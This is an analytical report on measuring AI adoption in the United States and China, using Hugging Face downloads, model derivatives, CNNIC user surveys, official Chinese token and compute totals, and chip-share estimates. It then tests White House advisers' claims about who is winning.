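Compressed versions of a model often have their own download counts. The 30-day download figures in *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), for example, cover only the main version of each model, so they leave out downloads of separate compressed copies.

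The number of times a model is downloaded can differ greatly from how much work it is used for. In an invented example, 11 software companies each download a small American model 30 times a day for a month to run tests, and 100 developers each download it once to use it. In the same month, a bank downloads a large Chinese model once and copies it to 20 servers.

| | American model | Chinese model |
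|---|---|---|
| Test downloads | 9,900 | 0 |
| Other downloads | 100 | 1 |
| Tokens per test | 1,000 | none |
| Tokens per developer or server | 1 million | 500 million |
| Total tokens | about 110 million | 10 billion |

The American model has 10,000 of the 10,001 downloads but processes only about 1% of the tokens. Counting each user at most once a day would reduce its downloads to 430, but that is still 430 times as many as the Chinese model has. No filter can show how much the bank uses its model, because the bank's 20 servers account for only one download.

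### Where the 17.1% comes from

Longpre and colleagues found that China had overtaken the United States in downloads. They used Hugging Face's internal records, counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. They restricted their latest ranking to models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to limit the effect of old software that keeps loading old models. The ranking includes image, speech and video models as well as language models.

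Models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of these downloads, and models from American developers made up 15.8%. The researchers assigned organisations to the country of their headquarters but left individuals unassigned to protect their privacy. Models from individuals made up 33.8% of downloads and those from international or online groups 23.8%, so more than half of downloads were not assigned to any country.

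China's lead of 1.3 percentage points also depends on who gets credit for repackaged models. The account lmstudio-community, which specialises in converting other developers' models into more convenient formats, had 16.4% of downloads, more than all American developers combined. If 55% of its downloads were of models first made by American developers and 45% were of models first made by Chinese ones, crediting the original developers would put the United States ahead, 24.8% to 24.5%.

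The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives much higher shares from the same project, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. These figures cover popular new models and imply about 6.1 billion downloads, but the paper counted only 2.2 billion in more than five years. The higher total probably includes repeat downloads, since the project's public dashboard uses data without the paper's limit of one download per day. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the dashboard and put the Chinese share at over 45%.

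Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had 41% of downloads over the previous year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand's *The ATOM Report* tracked about 1,500 language models and found that by March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

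| Count | Period | What it covers | China | United States | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Year to August 2025 | New models of all kinds, one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| The Decoder | 2025 | Popular new models, probably with repeat downloads | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads on the platform | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
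| *The ATOM Report* | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 56% | 36% | 61% |

China's share of all downloads more than triples between the first row and the last, but its share of combined Chinese and US downloads stays between 52% and 61%. The evidence for a modest Chinese lead over the United States is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular share of the world total. However, all four counts use data from the same platform, so errors in that data could affect all of them.

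Cumulative totals also understate recent change. In the year to March 2026, the Chinese models in *The ATOM Report* gained 1.05 billion downloads and the American ones 546 million. Chinese models accounted for about 62% of the year's downloads across the three regions.

### Three billion downloads of Qwen

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) compares this with Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion for Qwen in 2026. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Hugging Face's counts for Google and Meta as 418 million and 227 million.

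News reports disagree about the period that the 3 billion covers. Rai says it covers the past six months, while Diario del Pueblo's *Qwen de Alibaba se convierte en el modelo de IA abierta* (2026) calls it a cumulative total. The cumulative reading fits the other data better. The monthly figures in *The ATOM Report* imply roughly 700 million Qwen downloads before 2026, and adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.7 billion. Downloads from ModelScope could easily account for the rest.

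*Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) attributes the figure of 3 billion downloads to Hugging Face's report, but it was Alibaba's own figure. Comparisons of Qwen with Google or Meta should use Hugging Face's count for all three. By that count, Qwen has about five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) reports a later count, from October, in which Qwen has about half of language-model downloads and Meta's share falls from 30% to 5%. It is an editorial on a machine-run news site, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Interconnects, the publication behind *The ATOM Report*, now offers a daily dashboard that could help check them, described in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

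### Models built on other models

A derivative is a model made from an existing one. Luong's count includes models that developers have trained further, merged with others or compressed. It also includes adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model's behaviour. Derivatives are better evidence than downloads of developers' interest, because someone has to make and publish each one.

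Luong found that Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by the end of 2025, more than any Western family of models. By August 2026 Qwen had 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen had been gaining about 180 to 210 derivatives a day. That rate implies around 110,000 at the start of the year, which is consistent with Luong's figure.

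Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's August count. Much of the gap may come from how each defines a derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. If the broader count was larger by the same proportion in August, it would be about 268,000.

Many derivatives involve little new work. If a company releases a model in eight sizes, and 50 hobbyists each publish every size at five levels of compression, the model has 2,000 derivatives without any further training. Counting derivatives therefore favours Alibaba, which has released more than 460 open models for hobbyists to compress.

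Lambert and Brand remove some of these copies by excluding GGUF and a similar format for Apple computers, and by requiring more than five downloads. Even after this filtering, Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Some spam still got through and caused a spike in Qwen derivatives in June 2024.

A derivative model can also be linked to two countries. DeepSeek made one of its R1 models by training Meta's Llama further, and people had downloaded it 4.6 million times by May 2026. It counts as Chinese if analysts classify models by their latest developer, but American if they classify them by base model. Analysts can use either rule but should apply the same one to every model.

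### Compare models of similar size

Small models have far more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run and more common in automated tests. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

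To correct for size and age, Lambert and Brand compare each model with others in its size group:

**Relative adoption = a model's downloads by a given age ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size group at the same age**

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days and a score of about 4. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron Super 120B scored about 11, also after 60 days. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. Some large Chinese models also scored high, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which reached 20 after 30 days.

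American models are more competitive than total downloads suggest. As of May 2026, the most downloaded model was American in four of the seven size groups, those from 7 billion to 250 billion parameters. Chinese models led among the smallest models and those above 250 billion. These rankings count all downloads since a model's release, so they favour older models such as Llama 3.1.

### From downloads to influence

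Lambert and Brand argue that downloads correlate strongly with other evidence of use and show the same trends. That may be true for the rise of Chinese models as a group, but it can be wrong for individual companies. Meta's models had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open models by August 2025, yet Meta was second in cumulative downloads in March 2026.

Luong gives downloads a larger strategic role. She argues that cheap open models attract developers, who adapt and improve them, and that the improvements attract more developers. The derivative counts support the first part of this argument, because they show that many developers start from Qwen, but they don't show how much the later work improves Alibaba's own models. A company that runs Qwen privately doesn't have to send any data back to Alibaba, and American developers can also learn from any improvements that others publish.

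Luong also cites an investor's rough estimate that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models. One investor's impression can't establish a national share, and download totals can't confirm the estimate because they don't show how many start-ups downloaded the models.

Downloads also don't give a country control over the people who use its models. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that runs on a bank's own servers. Darth Sahara reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models. If it did, existing copies would keep working, but foreign developers who wanted a better model would have to wait for the rules to change or build on another country's model.

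## Estimate AI use inside China

Model downloads, website visits and router traffic reveal little about AI use in China, which probably has more AI users than any other country. Official Chinese sources report more than 700 million users and about 500 trillion tokens a day for mid-2026. These are the most useful figures on China's home market, but the reports that quote them seldom explain what they include, so it is safer to convert them into ranges.

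### What foreign trackers miss

The leading American chatbots are unavailable in China, so most users there rely on domestic services, often through phone apps that website data don't cover. Microsoft's adoption estimate adds phone users in proportion to mobile web traffic, so a chatbot that people open only as an app has little effect on the estimate.

OpenRouter also captures little of the AI use in China. *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, a personal blog post, puts 6% of OpenRouter's users in China and 47% in the United States. China's official total for June is about 3,500 trillion tokens a week, 15 times OpenRouter's weekly traffic in early December. If both figures count tokens the same way, adding China's tokens to the earlier estimate of world traffic lowers OpenRouter's maximum share in October from about a third to about 4%.

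### 700 million users

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) has surveyed internet use since 1997 and reports twice a year. The 2025 figures below come from Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) and *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The latest come from 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026). The first row is calculated from the increases that Xinhua reports.

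| Date | Generative AI users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| First half of 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

The percentages are shares of the whole population, since 602 million is 42.8% of about 1.4 billion. The December 2025 figure would be 54% of China's 1.125 billion internet users. The latest total is an estimate, according to Xinhua's report on the same release, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026). CNNIC presumably scales up the answers of a sample rather than counting accounts.

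For mid-2025, CNNIC's survey estimate of 515 million AI users in China is about 2.6 times Microsoft's estimate of 195 million, which is based on device data. In the United States, the self-reported rate of AI use (53%) was 1.9 times Microsoft's rate. Much of the gap in China may therefore come from the difference between asking people and observing their devices. The rest could come from popular Chinese apps missing from Microsoft's list of AI services.

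Mixing the two methods gives a meaningless share. Dividing CNNIC's 700 million users by the one billion in Microsoft's latest world estimate would give China 70% of the world's AI users.

CNNIC has some reason to prefer a broad definition of a user. The foreword to CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) thanks the industry ministry and the National Bureau of Statistics for their guidance, and the September release presents AI adoption alongside the government's AI policies. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an analyst should look up the survey question before comparing them with another country's.

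The surveys also provide some evidence about whose models people use. China Daily (2025) reports that more than 90% of users named domestic models as their first choice. That supports assigning most Chinese use to Chinese model makers, although it doesn't show what share of requests goes to domestic models.

CCTV News (央视新闻) reports that over 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers used AI in June 2026. The US Census Bureau put the share of US manufacturers using AI at about 12% in late 2025, but its figure includes the smallest firms, so we can't use the two figures to tell which country's manufacturers use more AI.

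### Does DeepSeek have 89% of the market?

Microsoft put DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89% in 2025. Domestic app trackers such as QuestMobile, which estimate how many people open each app in a month, also rank ByteDance's Doubao highly. Both results can be right if they cover different services and devices.

Microsoft calculated its adoption rate from a list of services that included DeepSeek but not Doubao or Kimi. The list also included ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which were hard to reach from China. If Microsoft used the same list to calculate market share, DeepSeek would have had few strong rivals in the data, so a share near 90% would be unsurprising.

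If *x* people use only unlisted services for every 100 users of the listed ones, DeepSeek's share of all users is 89 ÷ (100 + *x*). This assumes that the 89% refers to people.

| Users of unlisted services only, per 100 users of listed ones | DeepSeek's share of all users |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 164 | 34% |
| 400 | 18% |

The third row uses real totals. If CNNIC's 515 million users include Microsoft's 195 million, Microsoft missed 320 million people, or 164 for every 100 it found. DeepSeek would have 34% of users if none of the missing people used it. Some of them surely used it on their phones, so its true share on these assumptions is higher. Doubao could still have had more users than DeepSeek, because many people use both.

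DeepSeek's use surged in early 2025, so an average over that year can differ a lot from an app ranking for a later month. A count by model maker would also include the use of DeepSeek's models inside other companies' apps, which an app tracker assigns to the app's publisher.

The 89% is therefore best described as DeepSeek's share of the AI use in China that Microsoft could detect in 2025. Each of the other sources has its own gaps in coverage.

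| Source | What it counts | What it misses | What the publisher gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | People who use generative AI | How much they use it | Evidence that policy is working |
| National Data Administration | Tokens processed in the country | Number of people | Support for a token-based industry |
| ByteDance and Alibaba | Their own tokens and users | Rivals' customers | Customers and investors |
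| QuestMobile and similar trackers | People who open an app | API traffic and most use on computers | Sales of data to app companies |
| Microsoft | Activity on Windows devices, scaled up | Doubao, Kimi and app-only use | Attention to its AI business |

### From 140 trillion to 500 trillion tokens

China's data policy agency, the National Data Administration, publishes national token totals. *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu) gives the series up to March 2026, and *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (CnTechPost, 2026) adds the figure for early 2025. *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (科学网, 2026) reports the June figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

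| Period | Tokens per day | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| Early 2025 | over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT |

Daily use apparently grew by 40% in one quarter and by more than 250% in the next. The change of publisher explains a little of this. CAICT says the June total was nearly four times December's, which implies at least 125 trillion in December, a quarter more than the National Data Administration's figure. If the March figure is also raised by a quarter, to 175 trillion, the June figure is still 2.9 times as high. Coding agents may have caused a real surge, but the coverage could also have widened further.

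The annual total is also hard to reconcile with the daily figures. CnTechPost reports 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day. If daily use had risen from 1 trillion to 100 trillion at a steady percentage rate, the year's total would have been about 7.8 quadrillion. A straight-line rise would have given 18.4 quadrillion, which is still too low. Either use grew fastest early in the year, or the annual and daily figures cover different things.

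News reports also keep repeating old figures. In August, *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026) reported on another CAICT study that still used the March figure of about 140 trillion tokens a day, and its headline presents that figure as the daily average for 2026. On 7 November, China National Radio's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026) repeated the figure, reporting from the launch of the World Internet Conference's blue books. Ten days later, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) quoted the state broadcaster's "latest" figure of more than 500 trillion, which had already appeared in August with a June date. Dating these figures by when the articles were published would wrongly suggest that China's AI use more than tripled in ten days.

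The agency that publishes most of the series also promotes tokens as an economic measure. Its head, Liu Liehong, has called them a "settlement unit" linking technology with commercial demand, according to Fortune (2026). *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) reports that he also sees them as a new export frontier. On 20 November, Liu promised better standards for metering and billing tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026). Until those standards are in use, companies may count tokens differently.

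### Check the total against companies and prices

Company figures can test the national total, but they have the same problems with dates and scope. The blog post on OpenRouter puts Doubao at more than 120 trillion tokens a day, without a date or source. That would be 86% of the national total for March, leaving 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. It would be 24% of the June total, which is more plausible.

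Market shares from the research firm IDC may not be comparable with each other. IDC credited ByteDance's Volcano Engine with 49.5% of tokens on China's public clouds in 2025. According to 第一财经, IDC credited Alibaba Cloud in October 2026 with 46.6% of the market for language models sold as a service. If both figures measured the same thing, they would add up to 96% and leave almost nothing for Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The Alibaba figure may count revenue, or it may cover a later period.

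Growth multiples are even less useful. According to TechNode, Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times more token calls than Hunyuan 2 in its first week. Without Hunyuan 2's call count, that multiple can't be used to calculate a market share.

Prices provide a stronger test. CAICT's average price for Chinese models, adjusted for different billing methods, was 13.46 yuan in 2026, roughly double the 6.8 yuan of late 2025. If this is the price per million tokens, the usual unit, 500 trillion tokens a day would cost 6.7 billion yuan daily, or around $370 billion a year. By comparison, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about $11 billion a year.

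So only a few percent of the national total can be sold at the average list price. The rest must be free, heavily discounted, cached or internal to the companies that run the models. The total of 500 trillion tokens could still be correct, but it isn't a measure of sales.

### Why Google's tokens are different

China's June total was about 11 times the volume of Google's API, which processed about 46 trillion tokens a day in October 2026. China's total covers the whole country, presumably including its consumer chatbots, while Google's figure covers only its sales to developers around the world and leaves out its own products.

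Even for identical work, the total depends on what the company chooses to count. All the examples in this table are invented.

| Counting choice | Example | Larger count ÷ smaller count |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens | The same Chinese contract becomes 6,000 tokens in one model and 8,000 in another | 1.3 |
| Internal use | A video company uses three tokens to sort its own videos for every token a customer requests | 4 |
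| Cached input | A coding agent sends 390,000 input tokens in 20 steps, but only 29,000 of them are new | 13 |
| Video | A model reads a minute of video as 15,000 tokens and uses 500 tokens of text to discuss it | 31 |

Differences between tokenisers are too small to explain an elevenfold gap. Cached input could explain all of it if Chinese companies count repeated material and Google doesn't, but there is no evidence of this. According to the blog post, much of Doubao's total comes from video and other consumer products, but the post gives no breakdown, so adjusting for this would require figures from ByteDance.

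Exports matter less. Chinese models processed at least 135 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the latest week, or about 19 trillion a day. Even if the national total included all of them, they would make up less than 4% of 500 trillion a day.

The comparison depends heavily on which tokens are counted. If Google would count only 9% of the tokens in China's total toward its API figure, that 9% would equal Google's own figure.

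### How many chips are in an exaflop?

Official computing totals avoid the problems of counting tokens. 央视新闻 reports that China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent computing", the official term for AI capacity, in June 2026, up 177% in a year. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) gives 2,450 exaflops for the end of July. These totals are hard to interpret because a chip performs more calculations per second on shorter numbers, and neither report gives the number format.

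| Number format | Speed of one H100, in exaflops | H100-equivalents in 2,185 exaflops | H100-equivalents in 9,800 exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, standard | 0.00007 | 33 million | 146 million |
| 16-bit | 0.001 | 2.2 million | 9.9 million |
| 8-bit | 0.002 | 1.1 million | 5 million |

The official total probably counts 16-bit operations. If capacity grew steadily over the year to June 2026, China had about 1,310 exaflops at the end of 2025. At 16-bit precision, that equals 1.3 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 million for legal imports and domestic production. At 8-bit precision it equals about 660,000, and at 32-bit precision China would have had nearly as many H100-equivalents as the whole world. The match with Epoch AI's estimate also suggests that the official count leaves out most smuggled chips.

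Computing capacity also depends on the type of chip. 文 reports that China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each at the end of 2025. That minimum of 420,000 chips would equal only about 147,000 H100-equivalents if they were all Huawei's Ascend 910B.

The last column of the table is a target for 2030. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, attributes it to a five-year plan that China's industry ministry published on 7 September 2026. Hart doesn't give the number format, so the target could mean either 5 million or 10 million H100-equivalents. Anyone citing it should find the plan on the ministry's website and check the wording, the number format and whether the total covers only AI chips.

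If the target and the current total use the same format, reaching 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 40% a year. At the latest annual rate of 177%, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. The target therefore implies a sharp slowdown in growth, although headlines present it as a huge expansion.

Comparing the token total with computing capacity at least shows whether the total is physically possible. A model does about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, so one that uses 20 billion parameters at a time needs about 40 billion calculations per token. At that rate, processing 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 11% of the 2,185 exaflops of capacity, which is plausible.

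Estimating use from capacity is much less reliable. Better software alone can raise output. 第一财经 describes a system that handles 75% more requests on the same hardware by using one group of chips to process questions and another to generate answers. Some capacity may also be idle. In the November speech, Liu promised to avoid low-quality, duplicated construction, which suggests that officials see a risk of it.

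Electricity figures are too broad to determine AI use inside China. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to 文, an average of about 19 gigawatts. If 1.3 million H100-equivalents used as much power per unit of computing capacity as AI chips worldwide, they would need less than one gigawatt, so ordinary computing accounts for most of the total.

### Give a range

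An analyst can combine these sources in five steps.

1. Choose a unit and a date. Mid-2026 is the latest date with official figures for users, tokens and computing capacity.
2. For users, put a foreign and a domestic estimate on the same date. Microsoft's lower estimate for mid-2025 was about 150 million. CNNIC's count has since grown by 36%, and the same growth would raise Microsoft's figure to about 200 million. The range is 200 to 700 million.
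3. For tokens, start from the official total and subtract what the other side of the comparison leaves out. Suppose customers account for 50–100% of the total, and new material for 20–100% of customers' tokens. The range is then 50 to 500 trillion a day. These percentages are assumptions, so the analyst should publish them with the result.
4. For computing capacity, use the official total in 16-bit format as the low figure. For the high figure, take Epoch AI's 10% location share and apply it to a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents, which is what 3.3-fold annual growth implies for mid-2026. List chips that Chinese companies rent abroad separately.
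5. To calculate a world share, divide each figure by a total from the same method. Microsoft's lower estimate gives China about 19% of the world's AI users in mid-2025. For a high figure, multiply the 800 million or so users outside China in mid-2026 by 1.9, the American ratio of survey to device results, and add CNNIC's 700 million. China then has about 32% of 2.2 billion users.

| China's domestic use or capacity, mid-2026 | Low | High |
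|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 200 million | 700 million |
| Share of the world's AI users | 19% (mid-2025) | 32% |
| Tokens per day, comparable with an API total | 50 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Installed AI chips, in H100-equivalents | 2.2 million | 4 million |

Checking whether a claim holds at both ends of one of these ranges is more useful than taking the midpoint, which isn't a best estimate because the two ends often follow different definitions. China has more AI users than the United States by either method, with at least 200 million against 73 million in Microsoft's data. The claim that China processes far more tokens than Google's API holds only at the high end.

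## Combine the measures and test a claim about who is winning

Testing a claim at both ends of a range, as with Chinese user numbers, also helps with claims that the United States or China is "winning" at AI. Many of these claims come from two White House advisers and from news reports about OpenRouter's rankings.

In June 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, told a conference in Washington that it would be a win for the US if in five years "American technology is, say, 80 percent of global compute", according to MeriTalk. Five weeks later, in Pittsburgh, his test was whether "American companies have, say, 80% market share". Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) reports that he contrasted this with a world in which Huawei had 80%.

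Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, told Axios that "the metric is market share" across chips, models and applications. He suggested counting tokens as one way to measure it, an idea Axios called aspirational because Chinese use is hard to track. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) quotes him as wanting the world to use "our stack, our chips, our models".

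The opposing claim has appeared in the press throughout 2026. In February, CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, said Chinese models had passed American ones in "global token usage". The News International's *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google’s Gemini in global usage* (2026) followed in June, and China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) in September. All three relied on OpenRouter or similar weekly token counts.

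### From a headline to a range

An analyst can test any of these claims in five steps.

1. Restate the claim so that it names a layer, a unit, a nationality rule, a market and a date.
2. Choose the measure closest to the restated claim.
3. Write down which way that measure probably errs for each country.
4. Find a second measure with a different bias.
5. Report the range, and check whether the claim holds at both ends.

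The first step catches many errors. For example, the Federal Reserve's chart of large AI clusters shows where the machines are, using data up to July 2025, and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of the same data, labels them "2025-26 estimates" and states that the United States "controls" about 75% of frontier AI computing. That 75% is the chart's figure for machines located in the United States, not machines it controls, and the summary omits the warning about the Chinese figures.

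The fourth step matters because measures with the same bias can agree and all be wrong. A fifth count of Hugging Face downloads, for example, would add little to the four that already put China ahead. Revenue would add more, because it favours the closed models that downloads leave out.

The table lists the measures covered so far. The bias columns show how each figure is probably wrong when read as a share of the world's AI chips, spending or use.

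| Measure | What it counts | Likely bias for the US | Likely bias for China | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips by designer | Computing capacity sold | Slightly too high | Too low: smaller designers are missing | Dependence on chip suppliers |
| AI chips by owner | Capacity that companies have bought | Too low if it covers only the five largest owners | Too low: smuggled and rented chips are missing | Which companies hold capacity |
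| AI chips by location | Capacity that reached each country | Too high if exporters misdeclare re-exports | Too low if smugglers misdeclare imports | Where AI can run |
| Large clusters | Capacity at known sites | Too high | Too low | Where the largest training projects can run |
| Cloud revenue | Spending on rented computing of all kinds | Unclear | Too low: ByteDance is missing | Income from infrastructure |
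| Cloud regions | Places that offer AI chips | Too low | Too high | Local availability |
| Model revenue | Money that model companies earn | Too high | Too low: prices are lower and weights are often free | Willingness to pay |
| OpenRouter tokens | Text processed through one platform | Too low | Too high outside China, unclear worldwide | Choices of developers who can switch easily |
| Website visits | Visits to chatbots' sites | Too high | Too low: phone apps and private copies are missing | Which foreign chatbots the public visits |
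| Device data | People who use AI, by country | Unclear | Too low: Doubao and Kimi are missing | Adoption rates over time |
| Surveys | People or firms that report using AI | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Use that leaves no public trace |
| Payment records | US firms that pay each supplier | Too high | Too low | Whose AI American firms buy |
| Downloads | Requests for open-weight models | Too low: closed models are missing | Too high | Developers' interest in open models |
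| Official Chinese totals | Users, tokens and capacity in China | No US equivalent | Too high beside narrower counts | Size of China's home market |

### Is American technology 80% of global compute?

Sacks's first test specifies a unit (computing capacity) and a market (the world). "American technology" most naturally means technology that American companies designed, so the closest measure is AI chips by designer. By that measure, the United States had a 96–97% share at the end of 2025 and had almost certainly passed the test before Sacks proposed it.

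The data omit smaller Chinese chip designers, but this known bias can't reverse the result. Those companies would need to have shipped about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, six times Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025, to lower the American share to 80%. Other interpretations of the claim give very different answers.

| Reading of "American technology" and "compute" | US share | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|
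| AI chips that American companies designed | 96–97% | Yes |
| AI chips that American companies own | 71% to about 92% | Possibly |
| AI chips in the United States | 72% | No |
| All data centre capacity in the United States, in gigawatts | 44% | No |

The ownership range is wide because the low end, 71%, counts only the five largest American owners, while the high end, 92%, would be correct only if every owner outside China were American. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. At that pace, these five alone would reach 80% around the end of 2027.

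The last row uses figures from JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which puts data centre capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, with China's share at 26% of the total. Most of these data centres also do ordinary computing, so the row is a poor guide to AI. But Sacks spoke of "global compute" without mentioning AI chips, so a critic could fairly cite the row.

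The 80% threshold is easy for American chip designers to meet. Foreign designers could increase their share fivefold, from under 4% to almost 20%, and the United States would still pass. But the American lead could shrink quickly. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, chips from the latest twelve months make up roughly 70% of the stock. If American designers' share of new chips dropped from 96% to 60%, their share of the stock would fall to about 71% a year later. The result in June 2030 will therefore depend mostly on what customers buy in 2029 and early 2030. The United States will probably pass, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia until at least 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

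### Do American companies have 80% of the market?

The second version of the test is less specific. "Market share" normally refers to sales, and "American companies" suggests the owner or maker rule, but Sacks didn't name a layer. His comparison with Huawei doesn't show which layer he meant, because Huawei both designs chips and runs a cloud business.

American companies earn about 79% of cloud revenue. That is too close to the 80% threshold to call, because the figure is a sum of rounded shares and leaves out any American firms among the smaller providers. It also includes a lot of computing that isn't AI. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about 91% of the combined AI revenue of the eight companies that Epoch AI compared. Those eight are not the whole market, but American companies probably have more than 80% of the market for paid access to models. Outside China, they pass the threshold in both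 cloud services and paid model access.

Neither result is close to Sacks's bad outcome, since Huawei has about 1% of cloud revenue and less than 4% of AI chip capacity. The two outcomes also leave out most possibilities. For example, if American companies had 60% in 2030 and Chinese companies had 30%, the test wouldn't determine who had won.

### An American share of the whole stack

Krishnan's claim covers chips, models and applications together, so it is the hardest to measure. In the invented world with three workloads, American companies designed the chips for 90% of tokens but made the model for only 30%. Averaging the layers would hide that 60% of the tokens came from a Chinese model on American chips in an American data centre. Krishnan wants the world to avoid both Chinese chips and Chinese models, so on a strict reading only the 30% that was American at every layer would count.

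Nobody publishes such a figure for the real world, but two separate shares limit what it can be. Let *c* be the share of tokens that run on American chips and *m* the share that come from American models. Then:

***c* + *m* − 1 ≤ share that is American at both layers ≤ the smaller of *c* and *m***

The lower limit can't fall below zero. On OpenRouter, American models had between 9% and 42% of tokens in early December 2026. If 96% of all OpenRouter tokens ran on American chips, which is only a guess based on the world's stock of chips, then between 5% and 42% came from American models running on American chips. The range is wide, but it shows that a country can have a very high share of chips without having a high share of the stack.

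Counting tokens, as Krishnan suggests, still requires a rule for assigning them to countries. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* argues that whichever power generates tokens most effectively will hold the "commanding heights" of a new international system, and that the main strategic question is who builds the token supply chain. That argument concerns who produces tokens, so when a customer runs Qwen in Amazon's cloud, the tokens would count as American because Amazon produces them, whereas a count by model maker would credit them to China.

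### Do Chinese models lead global use?

This claim means that models from Chinese developers process more tokens worldwide than models from American developers. On OpenRouter, the Chinese models do process more tokens, but not more requests.

OpenRouter's data doesn't support the word "global". Chu wrote that AI models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens in the second week of October 2026, but that was OpenRouter's total. Google's API alone handled about 323 trillion a week that month, so 172 trillion can't be the worldwide total. The News International claimed in its headline that Chinese models overtook ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's users don't go through OpenRouter, so the rankings don't count them. Yicai Global, which reports the same rankings every week, tells readers not to equate them with global market share.

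Measures with different biases don't support the claim that China leads overall. American services had 93% of visits to leading AI websites in August 2025, and the two largest American model companies earn about ten times as much as six leading Chinese ones. Both figures probably understate Chinese use, but by unknown amounts. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, concedes that traffic on the companies' own services "dwarfs the router".

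The claim could still be true, for a reason missing from the headlines. China's official total is about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly all of it presumably from Chinese models, and OpenRouter adds about 19 trillion. Google's API and OpenAI's, using the last published figure for OpenAI, together process about 55 trillion a day. If China's official total is comparable with these figures, American models lead only if they process more than nine times that 55 trillion once Anthropic, the cloud companies and the chat apps are counted. If only 50 trillion of China's total is comparable, they need just 1.3 times as much, which they very likely exceed. The evidence is too weak to establish which country's models process the most tokens, and the answer depends far more on use inside China than on the use OpenRouter can record.

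### How the home market changes the answer

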